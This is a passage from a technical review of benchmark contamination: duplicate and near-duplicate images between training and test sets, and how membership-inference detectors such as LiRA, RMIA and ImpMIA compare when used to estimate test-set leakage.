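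Across six architectures, the average error rose by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. Only two architectures swapped places in the ranking on CIFAR-10, and none did on CIFAR-100, so in 2019 the duplicates had inflated every model's score about equally.

In ImageNet, exact copies of validation images in the training set lower measured accuracy. Ramos and colleagues found 789 validation images with a practically identical training image, and 778 of them had a different label in the training set. Excluding these validation images raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.8 points. Perhaps the dataset's builders removed identical pictures within each class but not between classes.

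Larson and Leach retrained a ResNet-50 on seven malware benchmarks, first with a random split and then with only one image from each group of near-duplicates, so that no group had images in both the training and test sets. The leakage rates for MalNet-Tiny, MaleVis and Dumpware10 are for the official splits, and those for the other four benchmarks are for random splits.

| Benchmark | Test images with a copy in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, without duplicates | Drop in points |
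|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | 17–18% | 63.4% | 52.9% | 10.5 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 |
| MaleVis | 51% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.1 |
| Virus-MNIST | Not measured | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5.3 |
| AndroDex | 44% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.7 |
| Dumpware10 | 15% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 (not significant) |

Larson and Leach attribute the 5.3-to-10.5-point drops on the first four datasets to substantial leakage, and the lack of a measurable drop on the last two to little or no leakage. But their audit found near-duplicates for a third of Malimg's test images. A better explanation is that the classifier is already 99% accurate without the copies, so $A_L - A_C$ is close to zero.

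Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, by more than half for MaleVis, which could by itself lower accuracy. Larson and Leach tested this by keeping the deduplicated test set fixed and discarding every training image that matched a test image. They then trained on either one image from each remaining group or all the remaining images, up to 2.3 times as many. The two accuracies differed by at most 1.3 points on all five benchmarks where deduplication had significantly lowered accuracy. Extra copies of training images did not help, so the drop must come from removing the copies of test images.

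The brain-tumour result is harder to interpret. When Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 leaked images from the test set, the balanced accuracy of nine architectures rose by 0.9 points on average. The best network stayed at 95.0%, and a ResNet-18 went from 86.2% to 88.2%. The leaked scans may be harder than the others, which would hide any benefit from memorisation. To check, Vangala and colleagues tested two general models that had trained on none of these collections. One scored 3.5 points higher on the leaked scans than on the others and the other scored 10.1 points lower, so the check did not show whether the leaked scans are harder.

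The networks also trained for only 12 passes over heavily altered images, which may be too few to memorise individual scans. The scans left after the removal are not fully clean either, since most of the traceable ones share a patient with the training set. The score could therefore stay the same because both groups benefit from leakage. Part of the task may not require looking at the brain, because the healthy scans come from a different source than the tumour scans. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as size and compression settings, distinguished tumour scans from healthy ones with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%.

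### Why a twin in training lowers self-influence

Copies also distort the scores computed from the model. If the training set contains two copies of a picture, removing one changes little, because the model still learns the picture from the other.

The least-squares model used earlier for self-influence makes this exact. Let $e$ be the error on an example when no copy of it is in training, and let $a$ be the value of $x^\top H^{-1}x$ in that case, with $H$ the Hessian of the total loss. Training on $m$ identical copies reduces the error to $e/(1+ma)$, and the self-influence becomes

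$$s_m = \frac{e^2 a}{(1+ma)^3} .$$

For the unusual example from the earlier table, $e = 0.4$ and $a = 1$:

| Copies in training | Squared error | Rise in squared error if one copy is removed | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | – | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0025 |

Each extra copy of an example makes the model fit it better and depend less on any single copy. A test that treats low self-influence as a sign of membership, like Cohen and Giryes's, would still flag the example as training data. But someone who uses self-influence to measure memorisation would conclude that the model had memorised the example with three copies least, even though it had learned that example best.

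Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this in a small language model, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights. Their dataset had 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and another 100 records in five versions each: the original and four copies with one word or word fragment of the answer replaced at random. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the model, each on a random half of the 1,500 records. They defined the influence of record $i$ on record $t$ as the average loss on $t$ in models not trained on $i$, minus the average loss on $t$ in models trained on $i$. This difference measures the actual effect of retraining, which the Hessian formula only approximates.

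| Average over records | Unique | With near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap between generated and true answer (BLEU, at most 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence ÷ second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of records without them, yet the model reproduced their answers far more closely when given only the question. Their self-influence was low because of the design, in which a model trained without one version of a record still trained on two of the other four, on average.

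The last row suggests a way to find near-duplicates. A unique record influences its own loss far more than any other record does, whereas a record with near-duplicates has several influences of similar size. Meeus and colleagues call the ratio of the two largest influences the Top-1 Influence Margin. To test it on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, they trained 1,000 ResNets on random subsets and computed the influence of every image on every other. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, while another image's influence on it was 0.6681. These two images are visibly near-duplicates, and the five images with the next-lowest margins also had visible near-duplicates.

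The experiment shows that near-duplicates in a real image dataset can influence a prediction as much as the image itself. But six pairs checked by eye don't give a detection rate, and a nearest-neighbour search in an embedding would probably have found the same pairs without training 1,000 networks.

An image's membership score can change when a developer alters other parts of the training set, even parts that contain no copies of that image. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that were easiest for LiRA to identify as members, then retrained. Among the remaining images, the share of members that LiRA found at an FPR of 0.01% rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The effect remained when they first removed 5,275 duplicated images from the dataset, so it does not depend on removing one duplicate and leaving the other without a copy. They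 suspect that ordinary images become outliers once the more extreme ones are gone.

### When an absent record looks like a member

The table for least squares also shows the reverse error, in which a picture that the developer never used can get the score of a training member. A picture's self-influence is 0.16 with no copy in training and 0.02 with one copy. The score is the same whether that copy is the file the tester holds or an identical file from elsewhere, and a near-duplicate has almost the same effect.

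Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how often this happens. They call the non-identical near-duplicates of a record its family, and vary two things independently: whether the exact record is in the training set, and whether its family is. Standard evaluations of membership tests compare a record's presence with its absence when no family is present, and set the threshold on the same kind of clean data. In practice, some absent records do have a family in the training set. If their share is $\pi$, the real false-positive rate is

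$$(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{clean}} + \pi\,P_{\text{family}} ,$$

where the two $P$s are the rates at which the test flags absent records without and with a family. Setting the threshold on clean data controls only the first.

Liu and colleagues' main experiment used news passages from the web collection CC-News. Of these, 200 had natural near-duplicates, such as syndicated versions of the same article, and 100 had none. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, half of them on data that included the near-duplicates. They then ran LiRA with thresholds set on clean data for a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. LiRA flagged 99.7% of the passages that were absent from the training data but had near-duplicates in it. If one absent record in ten had such near-duplicates, the real FPR would be about 11% instead of 1%.

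Liu and colleagues set one loss threshold for all passages, aiming for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. The threshold stayed below that rate for the controls, which had no near-duplicates, flagging only 1.2% of them, but it flagged 88% of the absent passages that had near-duplicates. On Wikipedia text, with the smaller model GPT-2, near-duplicates raised LiRA's FPR from 1.4% to 81%.

Deduplicating the training data did not stop the test from flagging passages that were absent from it. Liu and colleagues used the standard overlap measure to remove passages that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences with a target, then retrained the model. When passages with 70% to 80% overlap remained in the training data, the test flagged 99% of the absent targets, at a threshold meant to flag 5%. Paraphrases with almost no wording in common raised the rate only to 10%, so in this experiment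 the model responded mainly to shared wording.

They ran the same design on image classifiers, with 48 CIFAR-10 images and a family of eight shifted or otherwise altered copies of each, all with the correct label. The AUCs for three different questions were:

| Question | CIFAR-10 classifier | CC-News language model |
|---|---|---|
| Was the exact record in training? (no family present) | 0.56 | 0.87 |
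| Was the family in training? (exact record absent) | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Was the exact record in training? (family present) | 0.52 | 0.75 |

With the family present, the image classifier gives almost no information about whether the exact picture was in the training set. At a threshold set for a 5% FPR, LiRA flagged 61% of members and 59% of non-members. Setting the threshold with the family included lowered both rates to 11%, so better calibration removes most of the false alarms but does not separate members from non-members.

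Language models keep more information about the exact record than classifiers do because they learn to predict each word of it, while a classifier needs only the label, which it can learn from the near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by training GPT-2 on the same news texts for both tasks. With near-duplicates in the training set, the AUC for detecting the exact record was 1.00 when the model learned to predict the text and 0.53 when it learned to classify it.

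### One exact record or a contaminated test

The error is serious when a dispute concerns one particular file. A photographer may claim that a developer trained on an unlicensed copy of a picture, when the developer used a licensed version with a different crop. A high membership score is consistent with both accounts. An auditor could include the near-duplicates in the reference models' training data, but would have to know what they are. In the news experiment, where each passage had up to eight near-duplicates, reference models trained on only one of them still gave an FPR of 70%. The FPR was 19% with two and 6% with four. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors give no verdict on the exact record unless they can rule out near-duplicates, and that they rely on the training set itself, signed lists of its contents, or access logs.

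For test-data leakage, the distinction between an exact record and a near-duplicate matters much less, because a near-duplicate in training is itself a leak. Flagging a test image because its near-duplicate was in training is therefore a correct detection, even if it would be a false positive for the exact record. The scores also seem to respond fairly specifically to copies. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, near-duplicates made the exact image much harder for LiRA to detect, while adding other pictures of the same class had almost no effect.

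This helps less with a typical leak, because the AUC of 0.69 is for pictures with eight near-duplicates each. With a single near-duplicate, the results Liu and colleagues report correspond to an AUC of about 0.56, the same as for an exact member with no near-duplicates. With 16, the AUC rises to 0.74.

Copies with the wrong label are even harder to detect. When Liu and colleagues gave the family a label that conflicted with the target's, LiRA flagged only 2% of the absent targets, fewer than the 5% its threshold was meant to flag with no leak. Nearly all of ImageNet's exact copies have conflicting labels, so a membership test that uses the official test labels would probably miss these copies, whereas comparing the images finds them at once.

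## How the detectors compare on image classifiers

Most comparisons of membership tests use only exact copies of training images with their training labels, so the results don't cover near-duplicates or images with conflicting labels.

### The standard experiment

The researcher splits one dataset at random into two parts, trains a network on the first, and checks how well each detector ranks examples from the first part (members) above examples from the second (non-members). Because the split is random, the two groups differ on average only in whether the network trained on them.

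Golbari and colleagues and *LeakBoost* both follow this plan, with about half of the 50,000 CIFAR training images as members. A developer would normally train on all of them. Networks overfit more when trained on less data, so this setup probably makes every test look somewhat better than it would in an audit.

Results at strict thresholds depend on very few images. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.01% allows only two false positives, so the second- or third-highest non-member score determines how many members a test finds. CIFAR-10 also contains near-duplicates, and a random split separates some pairs. A few non-members with near-duplicates in the training set could raise the threshold and cause the test to miss real members. To reduce the noise, Golbari and colleagues average results over five target models per dataset, each trained on a different random set of images.

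### Choices that change the result

**Training-set size.** Bai and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-100, with between 8 and 256 images per class. One of their tests, Attack-P, compares an image's loss with the losses of known non-members, which ranks the images exactly as a plain loss threshold does. The table gives the median TPR at an FPR of 1%, with 64 reference models for LiRA and RMIA:

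| Images per class | LiRA | RMIA | Attack-P (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97% | 99% | 33% |
| 16 | 71% | 77% | 7% |
| 32 | 57% | 54% | 3% |
| 64 | 42% | 34% | 2% |
| 128 | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| 256 | 19% | 14% | 1% |

RMIA is slightly ahead with the smallest training sets and LiRA with the larger ones. With 128 or more images per class, the loss does no better than guessing. The number of images per class seems to matter more than the total. LiRA found 19% of the members with 256 images in each of 100 classes, but 4% with 2,048 in each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, even though that training set was only a fifth smaller.

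The inverse-Hessian attack was an exception to this pattern on the tissue images of PatchCamelyon. With 16,384 images per class, it found 5% of the members at an FPR of 1%, while LiRA had fallen to chance. Its results varied a lot between repeats, and it had access to every other training record.

**Overfitting.** The three training recipes of Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, described earlier, show how far overfitting affects the gap between LiRA and the loss threshold:

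| Training | CIFAR-10 AUC: loss | LiRA | CIFAR-100 AUC: loss | LiRA | CIFAR-100 TPR at 0.1% FPR: loss | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.10% | 15.8% |
| Against overfitting | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.16% | 3.1% |
| Same, from a pretrained network | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.16% | 2.4% |

LiRA stays ahead throughout, but its lead in AUC on CIFAR-10 shrinks from about 0.165 to 0.035 when the networks overfit less. Comparing detectors on badly overfitted networks therefore exaggerates the benefit of reference models. The choice of metric can also reverse the detectors' ranking. On the CIFAR-10 networks trained to limit overfitting, offline LiRA had a lower AUC than the loss threshold (0.49 against 0.56) but found five times as many members at an FPR of 0.1%.

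**Augmentation.** Random crops and flips weakened Cohen and Giryes's self-influence attack, even the version adapted to augmentation. Testers can usually recover some of the lost signal by also scoring altered copies of each image, as LiRA does. Bai and colleagues found that this made almost no difference when only the last layer had been fine-tuned.

**The share of members and the source of the non-members.** TPR, FPR and AUC are computed separately within members and non-members, so changing the share of members does not change them directly. But the share can mislead a tester who trains reference models on half of the candidate pool, because that half may be much larger than the real training set. Using non-members from another source affects the results more directly, because the network may be less confident about them for reasons unrelated to membership. Golbari and colleagues varied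 both the share and the source in their comparison.

### ImpMIA's comparison with the standard split

Golbari and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which is larger than CIFAR-10 but has the same ten classes. They trained each classifier on 25,000 images for 400 passes, with random crops and flips. The output-only tests that rely on reference models used 256 of them. One of these tests, Attack-R, uses the reference models' losses to set a separate loss threshold for each image.

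In the first setting, the tester knows how the developer trained the model. The members and non-members come from the same source in equal numbers. The TPR is measured at an FPR of 0.01%, where random guessing would find 0.01% of the members.

| Test | CIFAR-10: AUC | TPR | CIFAR-100: AUC | TPR | CINIC-10: AUC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-P (loss) | 0.59 | 0.01% | 0.81 | 0.00% | 0.70 | 0.00% |
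| Attack-R | 0.67 | 2.56% | 0.88 | 19.04% | 0.78 | 4.62% |
| LiRA, online | 0.75 | 5.28% | 0.95 | 24.26% | 0.86 | 7.59% |
| RMIA, online | 0.74 | 1.48% | 0.94 | 14.69% | 0.84 | 0.24% |
| RMIA, offline | 0.73 | 3.47% | 0.93 | 25.98% | 0.83 | 0.24% |
| Gradient norm | 0.61 | 0.01% | 0.83 | 0.01% | 0.74 | 0.00% |
| Self-influence (adaSIF) | 0.62 | 0.01% | 0.87 | 0.03% | 0.75 | 0.00% |
| ImpMIA | 0.71 | 1.48% | 0.90 | 9.66% | 0.82 | 3.67% |

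Compared with the loss, the gradient norm raises the AUC by 0.02 to 0.04 and self-influence raises it by 0.03 to 0.06. Some of the gradient norm's gain may come from averaging over each image and its mirror image, which Golbari and colleagues describe doing for the gradient norm but not for Attack-P. At the strict threshold, all three scores are useless because easy non-members score like members.

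ImpMIA is the only test without reference models that finds a useful number of members at the strict threshold. LiRA finds two to four times as many.

### The same tests when the tester knows less

In the second setting, the pool of 80,000 images contains 25,000 members, 5,000 non-members from the same source, and 50,000 non-members from other collections. The tester does not know the training settings or the share of members, and trains the reference models on random halves of the pool. These models use a batch size of 200 instead of the real model's 100, a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten times the weight decay, and 100 passes instead of 400.

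| Test | CIFAR-10: AUC | TPR | CIFAR-100: AUC | TPR | CINIC-10: AUC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-P (loss) | 0.76 | 0.02% | 0.89 | 0.01% | 0.83 | 0.01% |
| Attack-R | 0.74 | 0.23% | 0.95 | 0.52% | 0.83 | 0.31% |
| LiRA, online | 0.80 | 0.55% | 0.96 | 7.90% | 0.88 | 2.27% |
| RMIA, online | 0.80 | 0.19% | 0.97 | 6.73% | 0.87 | 0.15% |
| Gradient norm | 0.81 | 0.11% | 0.93 | 0.10% | 0.85 | 0.09% |
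| Self-influence (adaSIF) | 0.80 | 0.05% | 0.92 | 0.01% | 0.85 | 0.01% |
| ImpMIA | 0.81 | 2.76% | 0.95 | 14.86% | 0.87 | 5.32% |

ImpMIA now finds about five times as many CIFAR-10 members as LiRA at the strict threshold. The difference is much larger than the standard errors, which are 0.34 for ImpMIA and 0.09 for LiRA. ImpMIA also had a higher TPR than LiRA on two other architectures: 1.59% against 0.62% on a VGG16, and 1.80% against 1.02% on a ResNet-50. In a test set of 10,000 images, 100 of them leaked, a TPR of 2.76% at this FPR would mean about three correct detections and one false alarm.

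Every AUC on CIFAR-10 is higher than before, although the tester knows less, because the non-members include images from other sources. When Golbari and colleagues changed only the source of the non-members, Attack-P's AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.75. The AUC against a mixed group is the average of the AUCs against its parts, weighted by their sizes. If Attack-P has an AUC of 0.59 against the 5,000 non-members from the same source and about 0.78 against the other 50,000, the average is the reported 0.76. The network's predictions are less confident for pictures from a collection it wasn't trained on, so a low loss partly indicates where a picture came from. Golbari and colleagues give the same explanation for the gradient norm's high AUC.

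When someone checks a benchmark, the test images usually come from the same source as the suspected leaks, or a similar one. The AUCs from the first setting are therefore more realistic, and the gradient-norm test's AUC is closer to 0.61 than to 0.81.

Including non-members from other sources can also make a strict FPR limit looser than it looks. An FPR of 0.01% allows five false positives among 55,000 non-members. If the 50,000 images from other sources are easy to rule out, all five can come from the 5,000 that resemble the members, which is an FPR of 0.1% on those 5,000. This probably explains part of ImpMIA's rise from 1.48% to 2.76% on CIFAR-10. The same effect should have helped LiRA, so its fall from 5.28% to 0.55% reflects a real loss of power.

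### Which missing knowledge hurts LiRA

On CINIC-10, Golbari and colleagues also took away one piece of knowledge at a time. These are the TPRs at an FPR of 0.01%, with standard errors:

| What the tester lacks | LiRA | RMIA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59 ± 0.47% | 0.24 ± 0.05% | 3.67 ± 0.95% |
| Training settings | 5.81 ± 0.53% | 0.92 ± 0.32% | 3.67 ± 0.95% |
| Non-members from the same source | 3.73 ± 0.70% | 0.28 ± 0.15% | 3.28 ± 0.41% |
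| Share of members | 5.70 ± 0.58% | 0.34 ± 0.06% | 5.19 ± 0.31% |
| All three | 2.27 ± 0.25% | 0.15 ± 0.02% | 5.32 ± 0.42% |

LiRA has the higher figure in every row except the last, though in two of those rows its lead is within the noise. ImpMIA clearly wins in the last row, where the tester lacks all three. That setting was chosen for the ImpMIA paper, and it is harder on LiRA than many audits would be.

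The mixed pool does the most damage because it makes the reference models less like the model under test. That model trained only on images from one source. Just three in eight of the pool's 80,000 images come from that source, so an average reference model trains mostly on images from other sources. A tester who knows where the candidates came from could train the reference models on the likely source alone. If the training settings are unknown, the tester could try several and keep those whose models behave most like the one under test. Golbari and colleagues cite a method that partly makes up for unknown settings, but it needs even more reference models.

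ImpMIA had its own advantages, because the pool contained the whole training set and Golbari and colleagues chose its settings using other models whose members they knew, trained and attacked under the same no-knowledge conditions. They ran RMIA with the settings its developers recommend for each dataset, and report that even small changes to the training procedure badly hurt RMIA's performance at strict thresholds. With full knowledge, RMIA scored 0.24% on CINIC-10, well below what its developers had reported, so the table probably understates how well a well-tuned RMIA can perform.

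Golbari and colleagues also simplified self-influence by ranking the images by how close their scores were to zero. Cohen and Giryes had fit two thresholds on known members and non-members, but a tester in the no-knowledge setting has no such examples. Golbari and colleagues ran the solver for four steps and averaged four estimates. The comparison leaves out two older white-box attacks, Nasr and colleagues' classifier and the attack in *Stolen Memories*, because their code was not available.

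ImpMIA kept its lead with a larger pool. With 250,000 candidates for CIFAR-10, 200,000 of them from CINIC-10, it found 3.00% of the members at an FPR of 0.01%, while LiRA found 0.54%. With no false positives allowed, ImpMIA found 0.54% of the members, down from 1.41% with the pool of 80,000. A larger pool has more non-members, so it is more likely that one of them gets a very high score by chance.

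### The LeakBoost comparison

*LeakBoost* compares self-influence and GLiR on four architectures: a ResNet-18, a DenseNet, an AlexNet (an older, shallower convolutional network) and a small vision transformer called ViT-4. All four were trained with random crops and flips. The final test used 10,000 members and the 10,000 official test images, and another 2,000 of each were used to tune the method.

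The method adjusts random noise until it produces nearly the same activations as the candidate image in some of the network's layers. GLiR then scores this synthetic image in place of the original.

The comparison doesn't include a plain loss threshold or LiRA, but the gap test's result can be calculated from the networks' accuracies. The gap test has only one threshold, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy and can be compared directly with the other detectors' AUCs. The first column of the table below was calculated this way.

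| Network and dataset | AUC: gap test | Self-influence | GLiR | LeakBoost | TPR at 1% FPR: self-influence | GLiR | LeakBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-4, CIFAR-10 | 0.523 | 0.527 | 0.534 | 0.811 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.578 | 0.885 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.557 | 0.546 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.552 | 0.586 | 0.584 | 0.530 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
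| ViT-4, CIFAR-100 | 0.610 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.838 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.653 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 30.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.638 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.591 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.685 | 0.743 | 0.718 | 0.678 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Self-influence and GLiR beat the gap test by more than 0.02 only on the ResNet-18. On the other networks, using millions of gradient entries works barely better than checking whether the prediction is right, as the gap test does. At an FPR of 1%, self-influence and GLiR find between 0.9% and 1.6% of the members, and guessing would find 1%. Two other tests in the study did no better: one based on how far an image must change before its predicted label changes, and a classifier trained on the activations and gradients of five reference models.

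These are weakened versions of the tests, though. For self-influence, the researchers approximated the inverse Hessian with a single step and did not average over crops and flips, even though the networks were trained with them. For GLiR, they kept only 5,000 entries of each gradient. GLiR was also designed to use the average gradient of a training batch, but here it was applied using only the finished model.

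*LeakBoost* reports that its method worked well on two architectures but failed on the other two. On the CIFAR-100 AlexNet, it found 30.5% of the members at an FPR of 1%, about 20 times as many as GLiR alone. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it did no better than guessing at that threshold. *LeakBoost* concludes that transformers and shallow convolutional networks reveal more under this kind of probing.

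That explanation fits poorly with what other studies have found about overfitting. ViT-4 classifies 72% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly and 68% of the test images, so it seems to have memorised very little, yet LeakBoost reaches an AUC of 0.811 on it. On the ResNet-18, which fits 99.8% of its training images, LeakBoost scores below the gap test. LeakBoost's formula also contains the average gradient of the members, which a tester without the training set cannot compute directly. An independent group should reproduce the ViT-4 and AlexNet results before an auditor relies on them.

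The method is also sensitive to its settings. On ViT-4, the signal was strongest after 80 adjustment steps and had almost disappeared by 200, while on AlexNet the best number of steps varied without a clear pattern. The researchers chose the settings using 2,000 known members, which an outside tester would not have. Feeding the synthetic images to the other three tests improved their results little or not at all.

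### Computing time

Computing the loss takes one forward pass per image, and the gradient norm adds a backward pass. Scoring 10,000 images with either takes less computation than one pass through the training set. LeakBoost takes 80 to 120 forward and backward passes per image, so scoring 10,000 images takes about a tenth of the computation needed to train one of these classifiers for 400 passes over 25,000 images.

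Golbari and colleagues report that ImpMIA takes 12 to 16 hours on one graphics card, while training 256 reference models takes about 48 hours, and they call ImpMIA roughly four times as fast. The 48 hours are for reference models that train for 400 passes on 25,000 images. In the setting where ImpMIA outperforms the other detectors, the reference models train for 100 passes on 40,000 images. If training time is proportional to the number of passes and the number of images, training these models would take about 19 hours, not much longer than running ImpMIA.

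Self-influence is harder to compare with the other detectors because its running time depends on how carefully the tester approximates the inverse Hessian. Cohen and Giryes's full version for networks trained with data augmentation would take about 45 hours for 10,000 images on their equipment, nearly as long as training 256 reference models. On the evidence so far, a tester with that much time would do better to use LiRA, provided they have suitable data to train on.

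### Which gains over the plain loss hold up

The most widely supported improvement is to judge each image against its own standard, learned from reference models. LiRA, which does this, beats the loss in experiments by Golbari and colleagues and by Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, and in most of Bai and colleagues' settings. Suri and colleagues found the same on small networks. The gain is largest at strict thresholds and shrinks as networks overfit less.

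An example's own gradient norm or self-influence adds little. Golbari and colleagues measured a gain of 0.02 to 0.06 in AUC when non-members came from the same source as members. Suri and colleagues used the exact Hessian and found no gain, so the other studies' weak results can't be due only to their crude approximations. In all three studies that tested self-influence at strict thresholds, it found hardly more members than guessing would.

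ImpMIA finds many more members than the loss does, whether or not the disputed setting is used, but its lead over LiRA depends on that setting. With full knowledge and non-members from the same source, ImpMIA found 1.48% of the CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.01%, against 0.01% for the loss. Even in the no-knowledge setting with only a tenth of the training set in the pool, it found 3.01% at an FPR of 0.1%, against 0.38% for the loss. So far the evidence for ImpMIA comes from the group that developed it.

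Some evidence suggests that attacks using a model's weights find different members than attacks using its outputs. Suri and colleagues compared LiRA with their inverse-Hessian attack on 500 members of a set of shopping records, at an FPR of about 5%. LiRA flagged 22% of the members and the inverse-Hessian attack flagged 23%. Their rate of agreement implies that only about 8% of members were flagged by both, compared with the 5% expected if the attacks were independent. Their few false alarms did not overlap. Nobody has yet reported how much the two attacks overlap on image classifiers of realistic size.

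The comparisons also don't show how much a gradient score could gain from reference models. LiRA calibrates its score for each image, while the gradient norm and self-influence tests use one scale for all images, so they may have done worse because they lack this calibration, not because they use gradients. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* cites work in which calibration improved tests based on the gradient norm as well as those based on the loss. None of these studies gave LiRA and the gradient tests the same reference models, as a fair comparison would require.

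## From scores on single images to a verdict on a test set

A detector that misclassifies many individual images can still show that a test set leaked, because its random errors largely cancel out over thousands of images.

### Estimating how much leaked

Suppose a share $L$ of the test images was in the training set. The detector flags a share TPR of these and a share FPR of the others, so overall it flags a share

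$$q = L \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-L)\cdot \text{FPR}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad L = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} .$$

A detector with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20% would flag about 2,000 images in a clean test set of 10,000. If it flags 2,400, the estimated fraction of leaked images is $(0.24-0.20)/(0.60-0.20)$, or about 10%. The standard error of this estimate is roughly $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$ divided by the difference between TPR and FPR, where $q$ is the fraction of images flagged and $n$ is the number of test images. Here it is about one percentage point.

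The next table compares this detector with one at a strict threshold, using the rates ImpMIA reached on CIFAR-10. In both cases 1,000 of the 10,000 images leaked.

| | TPR 60%, FPR 20% | TPR 2.76%, FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked images flagged | 600 | 28 |
| Clean images flagged | 1,800 | 1 |
| Share of flagged images that leaked | 25% | 97% |
| Standard error of the estimated leaked share | 1.1 points | 1.9 points |

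The loose threshold is better for estimating how much of the test set leaked, and the strict one for identifying which images did. Even with pooling, a detector that flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members would estimate the leaked share with a standard error of five percentage points.

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, use the same estimator and prove that it is right on average if every image was equally likely to end up in training. They measure the TPR and FPR on reference models, each trained on a random half of the images. They tested the estimator on sets of 500 images, with RMIA as the detector and true leaked shares from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, at the share where it was largest. The raw count uses the flagged share as its estimate of the leaked share.

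| Network and dataset | 1 reference model: raw count | Corrected | 42 reference models: raw count | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 48.2 | 18.4 | 28.9 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.8 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Wide ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 14.8 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 1.8 |

Tong and colleagues say that one reference model keeps the error below 10 points, but the second row is an exception. An error of five points hardly matters if half the test set leaked, but it would hide a leak of 3%, which is about the rate of duplicates in CIFAR-10.

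Real leaks are also not random samples. When the developer picked images by how hard they were to classify, the worst average error rose from 6 to 11 points. If most leaked images are easy, training changes their scores very little, and the detector finds a smaller share of them than its average TPR, so the estimate is too low.

### The 2018 test for leaked validation images

*Déjà Vu* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2018) addresses the case where a developer, through cheating or carelessness, trains on some of ImageNet's validation images and then reports an inflated validation accuracy. This is possible because the validation labels are public. The labels of the official test set are mostly private, so that set is a natural clean reference.

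The test records the network's confidence on every image in both sets, meaning the highest probability it gives to any class. This needs no labels. For each confidence level, the tester then computes the share of images in each set that fall below it. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. With $n$ and $m$ images in the two sets, the tester concludes that validation images leaked if the distance exceeds

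$$t = \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of a false alarm. For 50,000 validation images, 100,000 test images and $\alpha = 1\%$, the threshold is 0.009, so a difference of one percentage point is enough.

Sablayrolles and colleagues trained two networks, adding a different number of validation images to the training set for each. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed if nothing leaked.

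| Leaked images per class | Share of the validation set | p-value, ResNet-18 | p-value, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.888 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.228 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 20% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 20 | 40% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The test is conclusive once 20% of the validation set has leaked, but it has almost no power at 2%. The threshold fixes the false-alarm rate, but the paper gives no detection rates over repeated training runs, so we don't know how often the test would catch a 10% leak. The test also detects only a difference between the validation and test sets. If a developer scraped the web and picked up photographs from both sets at the same rate, the two confidence distributions would shift together and the test would miss the leak.

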